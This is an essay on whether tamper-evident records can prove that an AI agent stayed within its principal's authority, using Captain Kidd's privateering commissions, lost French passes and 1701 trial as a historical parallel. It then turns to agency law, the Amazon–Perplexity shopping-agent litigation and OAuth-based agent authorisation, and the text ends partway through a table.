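# Captain Kidd's Missing Papers and Whether Tamper-Evident Records Can Prove an AI Agent Acted Within Its Authority

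## How privateers and AI agents act under someone else's authority

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a government authorised to capture enemy ships in wartime. The word also referred to the ship's captain and crew. European rulers licensed privateers from at least the thirteenth century until 1856, when the major European powers agreed to abolish the practice. Privateering gave rulers extra naval force at little public cost, because private investors fitted out the ships and crews took a share of the captures instead of wages. But the crews acted in the ruler's name far from anyone who could supervise them, so officials had to judge afterwards, from papers and witnesses, whether they had kept to what the ruler had allowed.

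William Kidd is one of the best-known captains to fail that test. He held a royal commission to seize French ships and pirates, and in 1701 a London court tried him for piracy. Kidd said his two main prizes were lawful captures because they had carried French passes. The passes existed, but he could not produce them in court. They were only part of the reason he hanged, because a jury also convicted him of murder.

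AI agents raise a similar problem of proof. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, buying goods or running code. It works for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Suppose an agent's actions lead to harm, and the principal maintains that the agent did only what it was allowed to do. Engineers can make the records of those actions tamper-evident, which lets a reader detect later changes but does not prevent them. The question here is whether such records can prove the principal right.

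### What made a capture lawful

To a merchant crew, a privateer and a pirate looked much alike, since both stopped the ship by force, put their own men aboard and sailed it away. The legal difference was the privateer's commission, or letter of marque, a state document that authorised a private ship to make captures. A commission usually covered one ship, under named officers, for a fixed period and against stated enemies. The owners or the captain also gave a bond, a sum of money they stood to lose if the captain or crew misbehaved. The captain had to show the commission to the master of any ship he meant to take.

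A captain with a commission could still be charged with piracy if he exceeded it, for example by plundering a friendly ship or by raiding after the commission had expired or the war had ended. An honest mistake carried a lighter penalty. Under the rules English lawyers set out in the eighteenth century, a captor who seized a ship without probable cause paid costs and damages to her owners, and privateers gave bonds partly to cover such payments. European states relied on admiralty courts to separate lawful captures from mistakes and thefts. An admiralty court sat as a prize court when it heard a case about a captured ship, or prize.

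### From the chase to the division of the money

Two classic descriptions of the procedure survive, both later than Kidd. In 1753 four senior English lawyers reported to the king on how his courts dealt with captured ships. *Early Prize Court Procedure* (Deak and Jessup, 1934) explains that the report arose from a dispute with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had stopped repaying a loan to British creditors in retaliation for captures of Prussian ships. Four decades later, *A letter and instructions from Sir William Scott and Doctor John Nicholl* (1794) quoted that report at length for John Jay, the American envoy trying to settle claims over captured American ships.

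The lawyers of 1753 were arguing their king's case, and they exaggerated when they wrote that every country in Europe had judged captures by this method "immemorially". Wright (1913), in *Prize Money*, found that English captors did not as a rule take their prizes to court before 1603, and that a court judgment became mandatory during the seventeenth century. The lawyers' description is safer for Kidd's lifetime. Deak and Jessup judged that the steps Scott and Nicholl laid down for an owner reclaiming a ship were substantially those that English courts had followed for over a century. The seventeenth-century treaties and ordinances they collected also contain the duty to take a prize to court and the ban on selling it first.

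An ordinary capture began with a chase and an order to stop. In wartime a privateer could stop any merchant ship to find out who owned her and whether she was carrying contraband, meaning war supplies for the enemy. The boarding party asked for her papers, which included her hire contract, the receipts for her cargo and often a pass, a document that showed whose protection she sailed under. Some treaties promised a lighter search to a ship that produced a formal pass. The captor could take the ship if her papers showed an enemy owner. He had to release a friend's ship unless there were other grounds to condemn her, such as contraband.

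In a 1916 memorandum quoted by Deak and Jessup, the British government argued that papers carried by a ship's own people had once been trustworthy because false ones would have disrupted the owner's business. Before fast mail and the telegraph, the merchant at the far end of the voyage had no other instructions for handling the goods. The argument is persuasive, but merchants did find ways around the difficulty. In 1693 the French Council of State heard a case about cargo aboard the *Rédempteur du Monde*, for which the only paper on board was an entry in the ship's register. A lower court had released the goods based on that entry. The council reversed the decision, holding that a register could not replace the hire contract and the cargo receipts, and noting that the crew had sworn the register was false.

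If the captain decided to keep the ship, he put some of his men aboard under an officer called the prize-master, who sailed her to a port with an admiralty court. Nobody was to unload, sell or share out the cargo on the way. In 1602 the English admiralty judge Julius Caesar ordered captors to return a Dutch ship, the *White Dove*, and fined them £100 for disposing of her goods without a judgment. As an exception, captors could sell perishable goods if the parties agreed, and the court held the money. Deak and Jessup suspect that rulers made these rules chiefly to protect their own share of the proceeds, and that concern for neutral owners came later.

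On arrival, the captors had to account for what they had done. A guide to prize practice in the U.S. Supreme Court's reports for 1816 reprints the French marine ordinance of 1681, which required the captain, or the man he had put in charge, to hand over the papers and prisoners. He also had to declare the day, hour and place of the capture, the flag the ship had flown, and whether her master had resisted or refused to show his papers. According to the same guide, an American prize-master delivered every document found aboard and swore that nobody had added to them or held any back. A later American statute, *Title 54 Prize*, let him explain any missing or altered papers instead of swearing that there were none.

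American judges were strict about who controlled these papers. In 1814 the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts held in *The Diana* that only the prize court could have custody of them. A year later, in *The London Packet*, captors had returned some papers to the ship's master because they seemed private. The judge therefore lacked the letters that might have explained the voyage, and he ruled that captors had no right to decide which papers mattered.

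The captured crew were questioned next. As early as 1497, the kings of France and England had agreed that captors must bring in two or three of a ship's leading men for questioning. By the time of the 1816 guide, officials examined witnesses one at a time, on oath, from a standard list of questions and without a lawyer to coach them. This was meant to get the facts before anyone had time to agree on a story. Each witness signed every sheet of his answers, and the officials sealed the answers and sent them to the judge.

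The judge first heard the case on the ship's papers and these answers alone. The captors could not ordinarily add evidence, and an owner who wanted the ship back had to show it was neutral. The judge condemned or released the ship at once if the evidence was clear. If it was doubtful, he could allow further proof, but not from an owner whose people had destroyed papers or used fraudulent ones.

Captors who broke the procedure did not always lose their prize. In 1814 an American armed barge took a Spanish schooner whose papers named a Pensacola merchant as owner of the cargo. Another man claimed most of it, and his agent admitted that the papers were a disguise to deceive British and Spanish captors. The American captors had not produced the ship's papers or asked the crew the standard questions. In *The Dos Hermanos* (1817), the U.S. Supreme Court criticized both failures and warned that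 it might in future refuse to condemn a prize even in the clearest case. It still upheld the condemnation because the irregularities had not harmed the claimant.

Condemnation was a prize court's judgment that the captors had taken the ship lawfully. It was very valuable commercially because a buyer at the court's sale got a title generally accepted as good against the whole world. Until condemnation, the captors owned no part of the prize. Wright cites an English decision of 1804 that a prize belonged to the Crown, which could release her before judgment even if the captors objected. After the sale, the investors, owners, captain and crew divided the proceeds, usually with a share for the ruler. The judges needed authority too. Wright describes an 1801 case in which a British prize court declared another court's proceedings void because that court, in Santo Domingo, had condemned a ship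 and distributed the money without a commission to judge prizes.

### How an AI agent acts

The corresponding chain for an AI agent takes seconds. For example, a company might use an agent to help with a lease dispute. A manager permits the agent to email one outside lawyer, at one address, about that dispute until the end of the month. The agent may not email anyone else outside the company. A grant is a recorded permission of this kind, which specifies who may do what, to what, until when and on what conditions. Its scope is the set of actions it covers.

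The work starts with an instruction in ordinary language, such as to send the lawyer the signed lease and ask whether the notice period has run out. Software passes this instruction to the AI model, along with background material and a description of the available tools. The model only generates text, so it cannot send the email itself. It can write a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, and the surrounding software then carries out the call. Here the call names the email tool and gives the lawyer's address, a subject line, the message and the file to attach.

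The company's mail service does not accept requests from everyone, so the software also presents a credential, a secret such as a password or an access token that shows which account the request comes from and what that account may do. A credential often allows more than the grant does. A token for the company's mail account may work for any address, in which case an email to the opposing side's lawyer would go out just as the permitted one would, unless another part of the system checked the address against the manager's permission. "Least privilege", the first of the ten principles that Bengio and colleagues set out for managing the risks of agents, means limiting such access to what the task requires.

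The message then reaches the lawyer, who may read it and act on it before anyone at the company knows it was sent. The software also writes a log entry, which is an action record if it states which agent acted, what it did, in detail, and when. Here it might hold an identifier for the agent, the name of the tool, the address, a reference to the attached file, the time and the mail service's reply. Sending the email and writing the entry are separate events, so one can happen without the other if the software crashes after sending but before writing, or writes the entry first and then fails to send the email.

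AI agents resemble privateers more closely in the permission they act under than in the evidence their actions leave. A captured ship came into port with papers that the captor had not written and a crew who had good reason to contradict him. When an agent sends an email, the company receives no comparable evidence. It may learn what the agent did mainly from logs that its own staff maintain, and the closest equivalent to the captured crew is the copy of the email in the lawyer's mailbox.

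### What "it acted within its authority" asserts

If the lease is later found with someone who should not have it, the company may say that its agent acted within its authority. That statement contains five claims and is false if any of them is false. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

1. **A valid grant existed.** Someone entitled to give the permission had given it, and at the moment of the act it had neither expired nor been withdrawn. For a privateer the commission was the evidence.

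2. **This agent did this act.** The email went out with this text and this attachment, and the agent sent it, not an employee or another program using the same credential.

3. **No other relevant act is hidden.** The agent did not also send the lease to somebody else. A hundred true entries for permitted emails do not establish this, just as a captain who brought in one lawful prize might have robbed another ship and let her go.

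4. **The act fell within the grant.** The recipient was the lawyer whom the manager had in mind, the document belonged to the dispute and the month had not ended. Kidd's French passes bore on this proposition, since they were his evidence that the ships were of a kind he was allowed to take.

5. **The agent and its principal met the duties that followed the act.** The manager may have required the agent to report each email or to file a copy. Captors had to bring the ship in, surrender her papers and wait for judgment, and Wright notes that those who broke the rules for keeping a prize safe could forfeit their share of the money even when the court condemned her.

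## Why Kidd could not prove his captures lawful

William Kidd was a Scottish sea captain who had settled in New York after fighting the French in the West Indies. In 1695 he sailed to London to look for a new privateering commission. There he and Robert Livingston, a New York merchant, proposed a private expedition against pirates robbing ships in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. The Earl of Bellomont, soon to be governor of New York, took up the plan. According to Wilson's *Piracy, Patronage & Political Economy*, Bellomont also represented four hidden partners, all high government officials: Lord Somers, the Earl of Orford, the Earl of Romney and the Duke of Shrewsbury. Kidd therefore had two principals. The king could make his captures lawful, and the investors decided what he should do with the proceeds.

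### What Kidd's papers allowed and required

Kidd held two commissions from the king. The Admiralty issued the first, against French ships, in December 1695. According to *The Pirates of Malabar*, it required Kidd to keep a journal and take any captured ship to the nearest port, where a competent court would judge her. The second commission covered pirates. Wilson recounts that the lords of the Admiralty doubted whether a licence to seize pirates' cargoes was legal, so the partners obtained it under the Great Seal of England instead, on 26 January 1696. Somers, the keeper of that seal, had a concealed stake in the voyage.

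Dalton (1911), in *The Real Captain Kidd*, prints a royal grant of 1697 that restates the main terms of the second commission. Kidd could seize four named pirates and any others he met, and he had to bring them to trial. He also had to keep "an exact Journal of his Proceedings", with the names of the pirates and their ships and the quantity and true value of what he found aboard. Harpham, in *The case of Captain William Kidd*, quotes another term that ordered him not to "offend or molest our friends or allies" under cover of the commission.

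Bellomont, Livingston and Kidd agreed the investors' terms in articles of agreement signed on 10 October 1695, before either commission was issued. Kidd promised to carry everything he took to Boston without stopping at any port and "without breaking Bulk", which meant leaving the cargo as he found it. He also promised to swear to this if Bellomont asked. The crew would sail on the terms "No Purchase, No Pay", where "purchase" meant plunder, and their share could not exceed a quarter. Bellomont would take four-fifths of the rest, and Kidd and Livingston would split the remaining fifth. If the crew received a full quarter, Kidd would get 7.5 per cent of the total. A court had to judge an enemy ship a lawful prize before anyone divided the proceeds.

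The articles also put Kidd under financial pressure. If the voyage had not covered Bellomont's outlay by 25 March 1697, Kidd and Livingston had to repay him. If Kidd brought home £100,000 or more, he could keep the ship.

Bellomont's sailing orders, dated 25 February 1696, repeated the instruction to bring all prizes to Boston. The only exception was that Kidd could take them to London if he met an English fleet sailing home under escort. Bellomont also told Kidd to write at every opportunity about his progress, his men and anything remarkable. Kidd seems to have neglected this. In June 1699, already back in American waters, he apologised to Bellomont for not having written sooner, "knowing it was my duty".

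These instructions differed. The first commission required Kidd to take prizes to the nearest port with a court, while the articles required him to take them to Boston. The difference mattered little in practice because England had no admiralty court in the Indian Ocean. Dalton found that the Admiralty's judge, Sir Charles Hedges, had recommended one at Bombay but that the Admiralty did not act on his advice. A captain who took a prize off India would therefore have to sail her across two oceans before a court could rule on the capture.

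### A prize that went to court

Within weeks of his first capture, Kidd had an independent record of it, meaning one written by people whom neither he nor his crew controlled. In May 1696, on the way from England to New York, he took a small French vessel bound for Newfoundland with salt and fishing tackle. He brought her into New York about 4 July, and the authorities there condemned her as a lawful prize. He had not taken her to Boston, and the money went on provisions for the voyage instead of to Bellomont, but none of his later convictions for piracy concerned this ship.

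He left New York that September with 154 men in a new ship, the *Adventure Galley*. Navy press gangs had taken many of his original crew before he left the Thames, and he had replaced them in New York, a port well known for its dealings with pirates. About fifty men died in one week at Mohilla, one of the islands between Madagascar and Africa. The repayment date in the articles passed while he was in those islands. By August 1697 he had taken nothing since the French vessel, so the crew, who served on "No Purchase, No Pay" terms, had earned nothing.

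Kidd then waited five weeks at the mouth of the Red Sea for the Mocha fleet, a convoy of rich merchant and pilgrim ships bound for India. When he sailed in among them, their English and Dutch escorts drove him off. Wilson believes that Kidd had meant to rob the fleet. Dalton replies that Kidd might have been looking for French ships in the convoy, or for pirates following it. Either is possible, though five weeks is a long time to wait for pirates who might be following the fleet. A reliable journal from those weeks would have been valuable evidence of his intentions.

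On the way to the Indian coast, Kidd's men stopped a small trading ship under English colours. Wilson says that they plundered her and tortured her crew to find the valuables, and that Kidd kept her English master, Parker, and a Portuguese sailor. Wilson counts this as Kidd's first act of piracy. Dalton says that Kidd hired the two men as a pilot and an interpreter, never boarded the ship and had no part in the beatings. Soon afterwards several of his crew escaped at Karwar, on India's west coast. In October two of them, Nicholas Alderson and Benjamin Franks, gave sworn statements in Bombay to the East India Company, which held the English monopoly on trade with India. Alderson said that they had found themselves with a pirate. The company was therefore collecting evidence against Kidd before he took either of the ships on which his defence would depend.

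### Two ships with French passes

The first of these ships was the *Rouparelle*, of about 200 tons, which was carrying cotton, sugar and two horses along the Indian coast. Kidd chased and caught her in November 1697 while flying French colours, and her Dutch master came aboard his ship with a French pass. William Jenkins, an apprentice in Kidd's crew, later swore that the master had "other Passes besides". Wilson notes that merchants commonly carried several, and that Kidd's false flag deceived the master into producing the French one. Kidd himself wrote that he believed the master had shown it by mistake.

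The *Quedagh Merchant* was a far richer prize. Kidd stopped her about 1 February 1698, again flying French colours. Her English master, John Wright, stayed behind and sent over his French gunner, who posed as the master. Kidd then raised the English flag. By Kidd's account, the gunner said "Here is a good prize" and handed him a French pass. Wright later told Kidd that the ship was in English employment. According to Jenkins, Kidd called his men together a few days later and proposed to return her or sell her back, because the capture would "make a great Noise in England", but they refused.

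Dalton prints both passes in the original French. An official of the French East India Company issued the pass for the *Rouparelle* to an Indian merchant from Broach, north of Surat, and asked French captains to help the ship on her way. The pass for the *Quedagh Merchant*, which calls her the *Cara Marchand*, is dated 14 January 1698, only weeks before Kidd took her. It lists her Armenian commanders and records that an Armenian merchant had hired her from a Parsi at Surat. The commanders had asked for it because their previous French pass was a year old and they feared being stopped for carrying an expired one.

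The passes were thus good evidence that both ships sailed under French protection, and also that the owners and hirers were Asian merchants, whose rulers were at peace with England. Wilson adds that Muklis Khan, a leading figure at the court of the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, had an interest in the *Quedagh Merchant*. Aurangzeb held the East India Company responsible for the loss, and an angry crowd threatened its trading post at Surat.

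Kidd's men robbed a third ship that winter, a Portuguese one, and nobody has ever produced a French pass for her. Their haul included cloth, opium and sixty or seventy bags of rice. Without a journal, even the order of the captures is uncertain. Wilson puts the robbery in January 1698, before the capture of the *Quedagh Merchant*, while Jenkins remembered it happening afterwards, on the way to Madagascar.

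### What was left by the time he reached Boston

Kidd arrived in Boston with very little of the evidence a prize court expected from a captor. He had put most of the captured crews ashore in India, and some of the others had left him in Madagascar. He and his company had sold the *Rouparelle*'s cotton and horses on the Indian coast for money and gold.

At St Mary's, an island off Madagascar where pirates gathered, the crew unloaded the *Quedagh Merchant* and divided her bales. Three of the men who came home with Kidd told magistrates in Boston that he received about forty shares. Jenkins put the ship's company at about 115. If most of them had one share each, Kidd received roughly a quarter and the crew three-quarters. The articles had limited the crew to a quarter and forbidden any division before judgment. One of the three men, Gabriel Loff, said that the forty shares were for Kidd "and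 his Ship", so part of them may have been meant for the investors.

More than ninety men then deserted to Robert Culliford, a pirate whose ship lay in the same harbour. Kidd said that he had proposed attacking Culliford and that his men had threatened to fire on him instead. Wilson doubts there was a mutiny, because Kidd had collected his forty shares. But several of the returning crew also swore that the men had refused to attack. Kidd could have received his shares and still faced that refusal if the crew divided the cargo before they quarrelled with him. Jenkins described the events in that order.

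By Kidd's account, the journal disappeared at about this time. On 3 July 1699 he told Bellomont and the Massachusetts council that his crew had destroyed it, according to the summary of his examination in British History Online's *America and West Indies* (1908), a calendar of state papers. In a narrative four days later, he wrote that the deserters had broken open his chest at a house some miles from the harbour and taken the journal, gold, silver and many other papers. A clerk's loose wording may explain the difference between "destroyed" and "taken".

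Wilson has a better reason for suspicion, which is that no other account mentions the theft and an honest journal would have exposed Kidd. But the ship's cook and steward swore that the deserters had threatened to sink the remaining prize so that nobody could carry the news home. Men who feared witnesses would have had reason to fear a journal too. However, the cook and steward had come back with Kidd and had their own lives to protect.

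The journal might not have cleared Kidd even if he had kept it, because it was an action record written by the man whose actions were in question. It could have given the court dates, positions and cargo lists to compare with other evidence, but it could not have shown that he had entered everything. The narrative he wrote in its place describes the *Rouparelle* and the *Quedagh Merchant* in detail but leaves out the Portuguese ship and the division of the bales, which gives some idea of what he was willing to omit.

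In April 1699 Kidd reached the West Indies in the *Quedagh Merchant* and learned that the government had proclaimed him a pirate. He bought a sloop from a merchant named Henry Bolton, left the ship with him at Hispaniola, and sailed north. By his own figures, he had traded goods worth 11,200 pieces of eight to Bolton and another merchant for the sloop, bills of exchange and gold. Kidd told the council that the ship and her cargo were waiting for him. When Bellomont pressed him in jail, he admitted that he had authorized Bolton to sell everything.

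Meanwhile, a Captain Nicholas Evertse had seen the ship on fire on 29 June, almost burnt down. Bellomont was sure that Kidd had ordered the fire so "that the ship might not be an evidence against him". He had no proof, and by then he was eager to distance himself from Kidd.

### Where the passes went

Kidd kept the two French passes through the desertions and treated them as his defence from the start. On 13 June 1699 his friend James Emott, a New York lawyer, delivered both to Bellomont in Boston. Six days later Bellomont wrote to Kidd that he was "apt to believe they will be a good article to justify you", provided the peace between England and France had not yet taken effect in Indian waters when Kidd took the ships. The two countries had made peace in September 1697, before either capture, and a commission against French ships was of no use once the treaty applied there. Bellomont was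 almost confident that it had not yet applied.

Bellomont wrote the letter partly to lure Kidd, whom he already had orders to arrest. He arrested him on 6 July. On 26 July he sent copies of both passes to the Council of Trade and Plantations in London, usually called the Board of Trade, and noted that one of the originals had no date. Clerks marked the copies as received on 20 September 1699. Government officials in London therefore had the text of Kidd's main evidence more than nineteen months before his trial.

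By the time Kidd reached London in April 1700, the Tory opposition wanted to use his case against the ministers who had backed him, and the East India Company wanted a notorious pirate to show to the Mughal court. The House of Commons had asked the king not to try Kidd before its next session and to have all his papers sent over. In March 1701 the Admiralty handed over the papers it held. A committee separated those that concerned Kidd from the rest, and on 27 March its chairman laid them on the clerk's table. The Commons Journals contain full copies of both passes.

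On 16 April the House learned that Kidd wanted his commission and some other papers for his trial. It ordered its clerk to deliver the commission and "such other papers as Captain Kidd desires" to the secretary of the Admiralty. Dalton takes this to cover the passes, as it surely did if Kidd asked for them. But the order does not list them, and they cannot be traced all the way from the clerk to the courtroom.

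Dalton suspected that Admiralty officials held back the two passes to protect Somers and Orford, whom the Commons were then impeaching partly over the voyage. He pointed out that Somers answered the charges against him the day after Kidd's execution. The timing is a reason to think Somers was glad to see the case closed, but it is not evidence of what happened to the passes. According to Wilson, they came to light in the twentieth century in the records of the Board of Trade, where Bellomont had sent the copies, so someone may simply have misfiled them. Wilson thinks it impossible to tell whether they were lost for a time or deliberately withheld.

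### Two days at the Old Bailey

Kidd's trial opened on 8 May 1701. In a case like his, defence lawyers could address an English court only on points of law, and the defendant had to question the witnesses himself. The court had granted Kidd £50 to prepare, but the money did not reach him until the night before. When the clerk called on him to plead, Kidd refused to do so until he had his papers. "My lord, I insist upon my French passes," he said. The recorder, one of the judges, warned him that the court would pass judgment against him if he did not plead.

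Kidd gave way, and his two lawyers asked the court to postpone the piracy trial. One of them, Dr Oldish, argued that if the ships had French passes, "it was a lawful seizure". When a judge asked Kidd whether he had the passes, he said that Bellomont had taken them. The other lawyer, Mr Lemmon, said that a letter from Bellomont confirmed that the passes existed, but that the defence could not get the letter and did not know whether the Admiralty or a Mr Jodrell had the papers. Bellomont had died in March and could no longer help. Neither Kidd nor his lawyers seem to have known that the House of Commons had received their best evidence that same month.

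The solicitor general proposed to try Kidd in the meantime for the murder of William Moore, the *Adventure Galley*'s gunner, since that trial did not require the passes. Some weeks before he took the *Rouparelle*, Kidd had quarrelled with Moore on deck and hit him on the head with an iron-bound bucket, and Moore died the next day. Kidd said that Moore had been a leader of men who wanted to seize a friendly ship, and that he had struck him in anger without meaning to kill him.

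Lord Chief Baron Ward told the jury that any mutiny had ended at least two weeks before the blow. He said that if Kidd had killed Moore over a few insulting words, the law would presume malice and the crime was murder. The jury took about an hour to convict. Dalton objects that Kidd had no warning of the murder charge and no time to prepare for it. The solicitor general said in court that the defence had had a fortnight's notice, but he said this during an argument about the piracy trial.

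The court heard the piracy charges the next day. Dalton found no sign that either of Kidd's lawyers appeared, and nobody produced the passes. The main witnesses against him were Robert Bradinham, the ship's surgeon, and Joseph Palmer, a seaman. Both had deserted to Culliford and were testifying to save their own lives. The crewmen who had stayed with Kidd could not testify for him because they were on trial with him.

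Kidd tried to prove the passes through the prosecution's witnesses. Bradinham said that he had heard Kidd speak of French passes but had never seen any, and Palmer said the same. Kidd then called a Mr Davis, who had sailed with him from Madagascar as a passenger. Davis testified that Kidd had handed the passes to a Captain Elms to read, and that Elms had said they were French and offered to translate them into Latin. This was some evidence that the papers existed, but Davis was relying on Elms for their contents.

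In his summing-up on the *Quedagh Merchant*, Ward stated the law in terms that favoured Kidd. If the ship had sailed under French passes, as Kidd claimed, "it was a lawful prize and liable to confiscation". If the goods belonged to the king's friends and there was no French pass, taking them was piracy. But Ward said of the passes that "there is nothing of that appears by any proof", and that as far as he could see nobody but Kidd had seen them, "if there ever were any".

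The last remark was unfair to Davis, who had just described another man reading them. The rest was a reasonable account of the evidence the jurors had, but it was badly wrong about what evidence existed. When Kidd said again that he had papers he could not get, Ward told him he should have raised the matter at the beginning of his trial. Kidd had raised it the day before, and Ward had been on the bench for part of the argument. The jury convicted Kidd, and he was hanged at Wapping on 23 May.

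### Would the passes have saved him?

Dalton thought the missing French pass could have changed the verdict on the *Quedagh Merchant*. His book, subtitled *A Vindication*, gives Kidd the benefit of nearly every doubt, but it also prints the documents that tell against him. His argument here is strong because it rests on Ward's own directions to the jury. Nobody in court denied that Kidd had held two valid commissions, and Kidd admitted taking the ship, but he could not prove that he was allowed to take her. Ward told the jury that a French pass would settle that question, whoever owned the cargo. With the pass of 14 January 1698 before them, the jurors would have had good reason to acquit him on this charge.

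The case of the *Rouparelle* is less certain. Her pass was undated, so the pass alone could not prove it was in force when Kidd captured her. According to Jenkins's evidence, her master had also carried other passes. Only the French one reached Bellomont, so Kidd had in effect chosen which of her papers survived. A judge who had seen them all might have viewed the ship differently. Under Ward's simple test, though, any French pass might have been enough.

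Kidd's own conduct would still have been a problem. In his letter, Bellomont repeated what Emott had told him on Kidd's behalf, that the crew took the two ships "violently and against your will". In court, however, Kidd claimed the ships as lawful prizes. If he believed they were lawful, he had no obvious need to blame his crew for taking them.

Kidd's handling of the cargo also weakened his case. Ward asked him why, if he thought the *Quedagh Merchant* a good prize, he had not had her condemned, and Kidd answered that his men would not let him. Dalton adds that Kidd was on his way to the nearest court that could have condemned her. That explains the voyage to America, but not the sale of the *Rouparelle*'s cotton in India or the forty shares. Kidd told the court that he had known nothing of the sharing, but three men who had stayed with him contradicted this. Selling a prize's cargo too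 soon was a plain breach of the articles, and a jury could take it as a sign that he had never meant to let a court decide. It did not in itself make the capture piracy, since captors who mishandled a lawful prize normally risked only their share of the money.

The passes also covered only two of the charges. The official report of the trial, the Wellcome Collection's *The arraignment, tryal, and condemnation of Captain William Kidd*, lists six indictments on its title page. Harpham counts five of them as piracy, which leaves three piracy charges that neither pass covered. Wilson lists only four capital convictions, for killing Moore and for taking the *Quedagh Merchant*, the *Rouparelle* and the Portuguese ship, and concludes that Kidd would have hanged for two of them even with the passes.

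The robbery of the Portuguese ship is the most damaging of the piracies. The evidence came from the deserters and also from Jenkins and two other apprentices, who had stayed with Kidd to the end. Bellomont reported that Kidd "denied absolutely" having robbed her. Even Dalton calls the plundering "undoubtedly an act of piracy on the part of his crew" and can only suggest that Kidd was forced to go along with it. Harpham describes Kidd as entirely innocent but does not discuss this ship.

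The passes might still have helped Kidd indirectly. If the jury had seen that he was right about papers the judge had doubted, it might have trusted him more about the other captures, and trusted Bradinham and Palmer less. This is the strongest argument that the missing passes changed the piracy verdicts, though nobody can test it now.

The jury had convicted Kidd of murdering Moore before the court heard any evidence about the passes, and that conviction was enough to hang him. Even with the passes, he would have needed a pardon to survive. The Crown reprieved all but one of the crewmen convicted with him, but Kidd was a much more awkward prisoner. Robert Ritchie's *Captain Kidd and the War against the Pirates* (1986) describes him as caught between the Whigs, the Tories and the East India Company. Wilson builds on that work and argues that by 1701 all three had reasons to want him dead.

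## What a grant of authority says and how it is recorded

Kidd's two royal commissions were official documents that named him and described the ships he could take. An AI agent's grant of authority may be only a sentence that a manager typed into a chat window. Months later, the company may be unable to prove who typed it, what it covered or whether anyone had withdrawn it.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

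Courts developed the idea of authority for human agents, such as employees and brokers. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006). Under those rules, a human agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what the principal has told or shown the agent. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Ratification occurs when the principal later accepts an act that the agent had no authority to do, and the law then gives the act the same effect as an authorised one.

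An agent can have apparent authority for a transaction without having actual authority. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately tells her never to order more than $10,000 of goods without asking. She orders $15,000 of goods from a supplier who has filled her orders for years and doesn't know about the limit. She has no actual authority for the order, because she knows the company has forbidden it, but she has apparent authority, because the company gave her a job that normally includes placing such orders. The company must pay the supplier, though it may be able to recover its loss from her. If the directors learn all the facts and decide to keep the order, they ratify it.

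An agent acted within its authority only if it had actual authority when it acted. The purchasing manager broke her instructions, and nothing the directors do later changes that. The time of each permission therefore matters. A permission written the day after an act may be genuine and may ratify the act, but without a reliable date, a reader could mistake it for permission given in advance.

The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the strict legal sense, and it has no beliefs for a court to examine. The court can still examine what the principal permitted and when.

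### The user's permission and the website's

Some acts need permission from more than one party. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon did not want the agent there, though customers did. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

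Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and sued it under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation. On 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued.

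Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box. If the bank has banned the borrower from the building, the friend's permission does not entitle the borrower to enter.

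On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Chesney's order and sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central finding, that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The judges reasoned that the federal law applies to a person who gains access to a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) adds that they worried Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

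The ruling was limited to who was accessing Amazon's computers under two statutes. The judges did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves.

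A shopper could therefore prove that they authorised a purchase and still have broken Amazon's rules by sending an agent to make it. To settle both points, an investigator would need the shopper's grant and the Amazon terms in force on the day of the purchase.

### How OAuth turns a permission into a record

A grant is easier to check if a system separate from the agent issues it in a standard form. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, already does this for ordinary software, so people can give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it for AI agents.

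Kasselman and colleagues submitted their July 2026 draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and, in September 2026, replaced it with a version called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Both versions are works in progress and create no legal duties.

In the lease example, the process would run as follows.

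1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the company's authorization server, a system that issues permissions, with a request for access to email.
2. The manager signs in there, preferably by a method that a fake website cannot capture, and approves the request.
3. The server returns a code to the agent's software. The software proves the agent's own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
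4. The software presents the token to the mail service when the agent wants to send an email.
5. The mail service checks the token and sends the email only if the token allows it.

In many systems the token is a short signed text. For the lease agent it might contain these fields:

| Field | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The company's authorization server |
| User | sub | The manager |
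| Agent | client_id | The lease agent |
| Service | aud | The company's mail service |
| Scope | scope | Send email |
| Expiry | exp | 10:30 today |

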